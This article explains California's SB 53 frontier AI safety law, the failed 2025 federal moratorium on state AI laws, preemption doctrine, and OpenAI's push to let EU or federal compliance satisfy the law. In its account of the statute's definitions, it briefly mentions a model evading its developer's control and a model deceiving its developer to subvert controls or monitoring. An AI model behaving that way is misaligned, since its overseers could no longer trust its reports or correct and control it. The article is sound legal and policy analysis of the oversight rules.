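# Federal Preemption Pressure and California's SB 53

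## What SB 53 requires and how federal law can override a state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American state law written specifically for the safety of the most advanced AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. For part of that year, it was unclear whether California would be free to enforce such a law, because Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). By then, SB 53 had already passed the state senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

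### The duties in SB 53

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025) and covers few companies. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. Most of the law's obligations fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that this group contained roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

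A large frontier developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. It has to cover, among other things:

- the capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, and what it would do on finding them
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft
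- its plans for responding to incidents

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.

SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), called this a "very light-touch approach". However, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. A developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little, but it must make those promises publicly.

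The second duty is to issue a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller frontier developer must report basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role third-party evaluators played in them. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, because some dangers could arise before release. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer, and are exempt from the state's public records law.

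Nearly all of this depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which has two parts. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both parts, although *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct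 as if any one of them were enough. The definition therefore doesn't cover a billion-dollar accident caused by a model's bad engineering advice. It also excludes harm from a model repeating weapons information already available in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

The incident-reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, large or small. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A developer whose model weights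 are stolen therefore has nothing to report under the first category if nobody is hurt. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These provisions do not protect contractors, including outside testers.

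Large frontier developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For the smallest company in that class, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, although penalties for several violations would add up. Smaller frontier developers must provide the basic transparency report and the incident reports but face no civil penalty if they don't. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a developer of either size.

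SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Wiener that would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire independent auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He accepted that California might need to act without Congress. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote in the veto message, which the Assembly committee reproduces, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, and SB 53 adopted some of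 its recommendations.

California has since added laws on AI auditing, but none of them requires a developer to undergo an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that SB 53 was still the state's only binding law on frontier safety in November 2026. In September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on two ideas from SB 1047, kill switches and mandatory independent verification.

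### How federal law displaces state law

A valid federal law could displace any of these duties. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even where state law says otherwise, and courts base the doctrine of preemption on that clause. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into express and implied, and implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. For each type, courts ask what Congress intended.

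The plainest kind of preemption is express preemption, in which Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court relied on that clause to block state guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares.

The wording of a preemption clause determines how much state law survives. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject has a broad reach. The federal railroad safety statute is narrower, displacing state rules only once a federal rule is "covering" the same subject. After a collision at a level crossing, the Supreme Court held that federal speed limits ruled out a claim that the train had been going too fast, but it allowed a claim about inadequate warning devices because the federal rules did not substantially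 subsume that subject. Other statutes forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, which defeats a state rule even if a company could easily obey both. A federal law on AI incident reporting could leave most of SB 53 in place or very little of it, depending on which of these phrases Congress chose.

Courts can find field preemption without such a clause when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that they infer Congress left the states no room. The usual example is the registration of foreign nationals. Federal law requires them to carry a registration document, and Arizona made it a state crime not to. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the Arizona provision even though it punished the same conduct as the federal rule. The Court is slow to draw this inference, and a detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself. Congress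 has enacted no broad scheme for frontier AI from which a court could draw it.

Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with federal ones. The Supreme Court illustrated it with a hypothetical about avocados. If federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state forbade the sale of those with less than 8 percent, no seller could obey both, and the state law would be preempted. A state law is also preempted if it is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could comply with both laws.

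Two further doctrines can limit preemption. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it makes that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues show that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and a 2016 decision suggested that it does not apply to express preemption clauses. The second, firmer limit is that Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to state legislatures, so a preemption clause must give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. The airline clause is valid because it in effect gives carriers a federal right to set fares free of state rules. A federal ban on state AI laws would likewise have to give a right to the companies that build or use AI.

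### Floors and ceilings

A federal standard can leave room for states to regulate the same subject. If the standard is a floor, every company must meet it and states may demand more. For example, the federal statute on releases of hazardous substances expressly leaves states free to impose "additional liability or requirements". If the standard is a ceiling, states may not go beyond it.

Congress does not always make clear which it has enacted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued under state law that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. The Court found that regulators had deliberately offered this choice because they wanted a mix of devices, to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags. A state-law duty to install airbags would have removed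 the choice, so the claim failed. In a similar later case against Mazda, federal rules let carmakers choose between two types of rear seatbelt, and the plaintiffs said that state law required one of them. The Court allowed that claim because the choice had served no significant federal purpose.

With a federal floor on transparency, California could keep SB 53's framework and reporting duties and add to them. A federal ceiling set below SB 53 would remove any state requirements that exceed it. A state can similarly preempt local rules, and SB 53 preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

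### Executive orders and federal money

A president cannot preempt state law alone. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, not a statute, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Executive Order on AI Federal Preemption or Federal Pressure*. Preemption comes from acts of Congress, or from agency rules with the force of law that Congress has clearly authorized, a point also made in Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*. When Donald Trump announced an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that such an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress in theory could, as LAist reported in *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

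Trump's order, signed on 11 December and printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is consistent with that limit. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard, and asked White House advisers to draft preemptive legislation. Under all three measures, a state law stays in force until a judge, an agency with power delegated by Congress, or Congress itself acts against it.

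The order also used federal funding to put pressure on states without invalidating their laws. Trump directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the remaining funds in a federal broadband program. He told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money. A state can refuse these terms and continue to enforce its law. If it accepts, the law remains valid, but the companies it covers face little risk of enforcement during the grant period, so the effect on them is close to preemption. How far an agency can go depends on what Congress has allowed for each program, and the order applies the broadband condition only to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

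Supporters of broad preemption have long cited the value of a single national rule and the expertise of federal agencies, as Adkins and colleagues note, while opponents stress state experimentation and closer accountability to voters. This debate has produced three main views on frontier AI. The first is that Congress should bar states from regulating AI. The second is that state laws should stay in place, but developers should be able to satisfy them by complying with a federal or European standard instead. The third is that California should legislate without waiting for Congress.

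## The case for barring states from regulating AI

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the 2025 Senate effort to pass a moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Other supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Bellan and Zeff reported in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (2025).

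### The patchwork argument

Developers sell the same model in every state, so supporters of the moratorium see AI as a national market that needs one set of rules. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said, according to MarketBeat, adding that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to the federal government. If each state writes its own law, a company may have to meet dozens of different definitions, deadlines and disclosure rules for a single product. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who introduced the moratorium in the House in May 2025, said it was necessary to resolve this patchwork. By then, lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, The Markup (2025) reported.

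Some opponents conceded much of this. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, accepted that companies find one law easier to follow than dozens, and that state lawmakers have fewer resources than Congress for complex questions. But the number of bills is a poor measure of the burden. When the Senate voted, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more bills were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, and companies don't have to comply with bills that never pass. The laws in force also covered subjects as different as election deepfakes and rent-setting software. Compliance costs multiply when several states regulate the same conduct differently, but no state had yet enacted a law on frontier safety.

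Supporters also argued that small firms would suffer most, because they can't afford lawyers to follow every state legislature. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said that complying with a patchwork "on a paper-thin budget has become a complete barrier to entry". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the same point about small businesses. Both statements come from *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements that Cruz's side of the Senate Commerce Committee published.

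This argument has more force against some state laws than others. Colorado's AI law requires developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which could affect a wide range of businesses. SB 53 was always narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) shows that even the bill's early text applied only to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing. The moratorium did not distinguish between the two kinds of law.

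Competition with China was Cruz's main reason for urgency. He said that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium was voting "to give a massive gift to communist China" (The Daily BS, 2025). If state rules slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on, the United States could lose a lead that it can't easily recover. Cruz also objected to state regulation on ideological grounds, saying that left-wing groups wanted to use "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

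The endorsements that his committee collected contain no estimate of how much state laws had delayed American developers, or would delay them. Tennessee's Republican attorney general accepted that overregulation and Chinese competition were both real risks but still objected to the moratorium's "broad definitions and broad preemption", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Concern about China supports removing rules that slow developers, but it doesn't explain why Congress should also remove a state's rules on deepfakes.

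Many supporters presented the moratorium as a pause in which Congress could write better rules. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it "a pragmatic compromise that prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast". The Consumer Technology Association said it would give Congress "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework".

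The main reply was that Congress had no such framework ready. Kiowa County Press quoted a critic who said the proposal differed from earlier technology policy in "the complete lack of any regulatory structure" to replace state law. Congress has sometimes preempted state rules to leave a market free, as it did with airline fares, but federal safety regulation of aircraft continued, and frontier AI had no comparable regulation. The moratorium also set no deadline for Congress to write a replacement, and ten years is a long time in this field. The Assembly committee that analyzed SB 53 cited a projection that some models would use 10,000 times as much computing for training by 2030 as in 2023. It also quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that acting early on thin evidence might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

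### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium in mid-May by 30 votes to 24, along party lines, as part of a budget bill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

The moratorium would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text. An automated decision system included any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. That definition is broad enough to include ordinary credit-scoring software.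 States could still have passed new laws, but they would have had little reason to.

Shortly before the vote, House Republicans added an exception for any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The other exception was for laws that help AI spread, and a law had to meet three conditions to qualify:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permitting and procurement in a way that helped adoption.
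- It could not impose requirements on AI concerning design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and similar matters, unless federal law imposed them or a general law applied them equally to comparable non-AI systems.
- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and no different from the fee for comparable systems.

The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* took the second condition to mean that general laws, such as a ban on deceptive practices, could still apply to AI. The wording made this less certain, because the word "and" linked the conditions, requiring a law to meet both. A consumer protection law would fail the first, since its purpose isn't to help companies deploy AI. A state's better defense would have been that such a law doesn't regulate AI and so needs no exception.

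In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, listed the laws she expected states to lose. They included the parts of privacy laws in 17 states, including Texas and Tennessee, that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. Tennessee could also have lost its ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI copies of their voices. The moratorium therefore threatened laws in Republican states as well as in California.

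### The Senate version and the 99 to 1 vote

Budget reconciliation bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule restricts provisions that do not directly affect the budget. On 5 June Cruz's committee released a version that tied the moratorium to federal spending. According to the text in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), it added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access, and required states to comply with the moratorium to receive money. Axios (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed a revised version because parts of it now had a small budgetary effect. By then its sponsors were calling it a "temporary pause".

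Cruz and Cantwell also disputed how much money a state would risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described an "optional $500 million state AI program". Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Cruz was using new money worth 1.2% of the broadband program to bind every state in that program.

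Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected from the start because of her state's musicians and her own work on children's online safety. At one point she proposed a two-year pause. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the period to five years and exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and a person's name, voice and likeness. The exemption applied only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI companies, so its burden on them is disproportionate almost by design. They concluded that the compromise would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and that companies would sue to test whether it did.

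Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She named several bills on privacy and AI that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July, PBS reported. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

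Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, issued by Cantwell's side, listed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with organizations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* also listed Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, 260 state lawmakers from both parties and several religious organizations.

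Their reasons differed. Republican senators thought their own states had useful AI laws and did not want to endanger popular internet grants, according to Axios (2025). Cochrane (2025) of Heritage objected in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* that Congress would sideline the states just as AI was beginning to upend American society. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes statements from a dockworkers' union, which wanted states to remain free to protect jobs from automation, and a highway safety group, which wanted states to keep their rules on self-driving cars.

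The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that included no federal protections to replace them, and its near-unanimous vote was not an endorsement of state AI regulation. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, later wrote that it failed because of how its sponsors fitted it to the budget rules, not because nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Blackburn left room for preemption once Congress had passed federal laws on children's safety and online privacy.

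### What the moratorium would have done to SB 53

SB 53 changed substantially within days of that vote. The version the state senate passed on 28 May protected whistleblowers at AI developers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 8 July, Wiener added duties to publish safety information and report incidents. If Congress had enacted the House text at the start of July 2025, that text would have applied very differently to these provisions until July 2035.

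The proposed federal ban would not have applied to CalCompute, even without an exception, because CalCompute does not restrict anyone's AI model. SB 53 required a state consortium to write a plan for CalCompute, a cloud computing cluster that researchers could use.

The whistleblower protections are a harder case. AGORA's copy of the bill dates from early March, and the state senate amended the bill twice more before its vote. The March version barred developers from punishing employees for telling the authorities about a "critical risk", and required developers to inform staff of their rights and run an anonymous reporting channel. California could have argued that these rules regulate how a company treats its employees, not the design, release or use of its models. A developer could have replied that the rules applied only to companies training very expensive AI models, and that "otherwise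 regulating" is a broad phrase. California probably had the better argument on the wording, but a court would have had to decide.

If California had lost, neither exception would have saved these whistleblower protections, because their purpose was not to speed up the adoption of AI, they did not apply to comparable software companies, and the March text set no criminal penalty. The state's general whistleblower law would still have protected employees in any industry who reported a suspected violation of law. But it doesn't cover employees who report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken, whom SB 53 was also meant to protect.

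The duties that Wiener added in July would almost certainly have been unenforceable. They were early versions of the final law's framework, transparency-report and incident-reporting duties, together with a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Unlike the final law, the July version would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General instead of OES and required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

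California could not easily have argued that these duties fell on companies and not on models. The House text listed "documentation" among the requirements states could not impose on AI models, and only a company can produce documentation. No federal law imposed the same duties, and no general California law applied them to other software. The exception for criminal penalties would not have protected California's bill, which provided only for civil penalties. Cantwell's list of threatened laws supports this reading because it included two existing California statutes that require AI companies to disclose their training data and label AI-generated content.

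Developers could still have published the documents voluntarily, and the Attorney General could still have accepted incident reports from the public. A general law against deceptive business practices might still have applied to a false safety claim. California could also have made violating the duties a crime to fit the House exception, although that would have made a "light-touch" bill much harsher. The Assembly committee proposed annual outside audits starting in 2030, which the state could not have enforced for the first five years.

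Under the Senate's funding condition, according to Cruz, California could have turned down its share of the new $500 million and enforced all of SB 53. If it had taken the money, the July duties would have been as unenforceable as under the House text. California could not have avoided this by rewriting the duties as crimes, because the Senate version dropped the House's exception for crimes.

Refusing the new money might not have been safe, however. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found that under a later Senate draft, a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, even unintentionally, could lose its existing broadband grants as well. If a state refused the new money but the Commerce Department withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have had to comply with the moratorium to get that grant back.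 They also thought that private companies could probably sue to enforce the moratorium, as airlines have done under the Airline Deregulation Act. A developer could then have asked a court to block SB 53 even if the Commerce Department had taken no action against California.

The Cruz-Blackburn compromise would have shortened the proposed ban on state AI regulation, but California would still have had to wait until the middle of 2030 to enforce SB 53's publication duties. Frontier safety was not among the subjects the compromise listed as exempt, and because the duties fell only on AI developers, they would have been hard to defend under its disproportionate-burden test.

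### The AI Action Plan and the September bills

The White House returned to the idea on 23 July, three weeks after the Senate vote, when it released an AI Action Plan that treated removing "Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" as a condition of American leadership (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan opposed sending AI-related federal money to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". It urged agencies to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding such money, and to give less where a state's rules might make the funding less effective. Tech Policy Press called this "a soft moratorium", although the White House accepted in the same passage that states could pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

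The funding directive was much weaker than the proposal in Congress. It made no state law unenforceable, and its effect depended on how each agency used its discretion. The plan also did not define "burdensome", so neither California nor developers could tell whether a bill based on disclosure would count. A Georgetown Law critique argued that the directive and other deregulatory parts of the plan had created unwelcome regulatory uncertainty for the technology industry.

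The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to evaluate whether state AI laws interfered with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. FCC chairman Brendan Carr welcomed the plan the same day in *Carr Applauds President Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The evaluation would not itself preempt state laws, but it could lead to an FCC rule that tried to. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that treating the FCC as a regulator of AI would stretch the act "beyond all recognition", and the Georgetown critique made the same objection. SB 53 would have been an unlikely target for such a rule because it regulates how developers manage catastrophic risk, which has little to do with communications networks.

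In September Cruz released a legislative framework for AI and the SANDBOX Act, and pledged to bring the moratorium back in other legislation. The SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations while they test and sell new products. It would not have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, because it covers only federal rules, but it shared the moratorium's broader aim of reducing the rules developers must follow.

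The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), a House bill, came closer to the original idea. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it on 16 September, three days after California's legislature gave SB 53 final approval. The bill combined a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws with a national framework and a requirement for a federal action plan. This partly answered the complaint that Congress was offering nothing in place of state law, although a plan for the government does not bind developers as SB 53 does. Neither bill had become law when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and supporters of preemption turned later that year to the annual defense bill and an executive order.

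## The case for letting federal or European compliance satisfy California

After the Senate removed the moratorium, AI companies could not count on Congress to override California's rules before the legislature voted on SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane did not name SB 53, but it was the frontier safety bill then before the State Assembly.

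In March, OpenAI had proposed a similar bargain to the Trump administration, under which AI companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government would get some relief from state rules (Insurance Journal, 2025). That plan depended on the federal government finding a legal way to override the states, whereas California could grant the August request by itself.

### OpenAI's premises

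Lehane's main premise was that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". This was largely true. Both the Code and SB 53 expect developers to write a safety framework, assess their models' risks and report serious incidents. They also target a similar group of companies, although the EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

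Lehane reasoned that if the duties overlap, a second set adds work without adding much safety. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that the company blamed for making housing much harder to build. Neither the letter nor the post includes an estimate of what the duplication would cost. The comparison with CEQA is also weak, because CEQA can delay a building project while officials review it, whereas SB 53 doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

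Lehane also argued that federal and European bodies could carry out safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. Even *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a hostile line-by-line critique of the letter by nomadsvagabonds, accepted that California should not be testing models against classified biological threats. But under SB 53, California officials would receive reports and enforce developers' published promises, which takes no security clearance. The bill included no state testing of models, and legislators removed even the proposed outside audits on 29 August.

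The final practical premise was that other states would follow California's example. If each state accepted the same outside framework, a developer could comply once and satisfy all of them, without Congress having to pass anything. This is a serious answer to the patchwork problem, but states could get much the same result by copying SB 53 itself, so the argument supports uniform state laws without favoring OpenAI's version. The value of that version depends on what the federal and European substitutes would have required developers to do.

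### What the EU Code required

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments for developers of the most advanced models.

A signatory must write a "state-of-the-art" framework that defines which risks it will accept and which safeguards it will add as a model becomes more dangerous. Before releasing a model, it must assess the risks and, if they aren't acceptable, add safeguards and assess the model again. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to proceed, give all the relevant test results and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The signatory also sends the AI Office an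 unredacted copy of the framework.

This is much more than SB 53 requires, since California lets developers decide how much risk is too much. The Code is also stricter about many incidents. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and ten days to report a death involving their model. They must report a serious breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a theft that hurts nobody. But SB 53 does cover a model's deception of its developer, for which the Code sets no specific deadline unless the deception leads to one of the Code's listed harms.

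The public sees much less of this material than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53 also allows redactions for reasons including trade secrets and security, but it requires large developers to publish the framework itself, whether or not they think publication is necessary.

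When a company publishes its safety framework, outsiders can check its conduct against its promises. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without following its own safety framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The allegation doesn't establish a violation, but the group could make it because the framework was public and SB 53 had made the company's promises legally binding.

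The Code offers little to employees who want to report a danger. It lists not retaliating against them as one example of a "healthy risk culture", alongside items such as staff surveys. The drafters saw gaps in European whistleblower law and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. None of this would have given an employee in San Francisco a right to sue under California law, as SB 53 does. The issue mattered particularly for OpenAI, which faced a backlash in 2024 for pressing departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company. Lawfare credits that episode with building support for whistleblower laws.

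### What a CAISI agreement required

The federal alternative required far less. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into CAISI, a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after release and do joint research with the companies on testing and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentioned no duty to act on those suggestions, publish a framework, report incidents to a state or protect whistleblowers.

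CAISI's August 2025 mandate also only partly supported Lehane's point about sensitive testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed the center to make voluntary agreements and lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The center would work with defense and intelligence agencies, so it had access to expertise that California lacked. But it was not a regulator and could not compel a company to submit a model. Its mandate also included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which is hard to reconcile with a proposal to treat CAISI and a European code as parts of one system.

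The testing argument became stronger in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the agreements support testing in classified environments. But they remain voluntary and still concern testing. If government scientists find a dangerous capability in a classified test, that finding does not show the public or California how the developer plans to manage it.

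### Signing is not complying

Under Lehane's wording, a developer would qualify by signing the Code, even if it did not follow it. PYMNTS described the proposal as making signatories "presumptively compliant", but Lehane's letter did not include that qualification. A presumption would have let California present evidence that a company was breaking its commitments.

The EU itself does not treat a signature as proof of compliance with the AI Act. The Code states that even adherence to it is not conclusive evidence. According to the European Commission, a company may also withdraw its signature at any time. Lehane did not explain what would happen in California if one did.

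The timing made this worse, because for SB 53's first seven months in force, a signature could have excused a developer from California's requirements while Europe was still being lenient about its own. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission would start enforcing them with fines only on 2 August 2026. During the year in between, the AI Office would not fault signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. In addition, the AI Act concerns models on the European market, so California could not safely have relied on it for a model released only in the United States.

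Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that worked on SB 53, argued that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key duties (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that most frontier developers other than Meta had signed the Code by early September 2025. The proposal would therefore have excused most of the companies that SB 53 was written for, without changing anything they did. OpenAI and Anthropic would have qualified through their federal agreements alone.

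Calvin also accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics, because it had subpoenaed his private communications about SB 53 during its litigation with Elon Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors.

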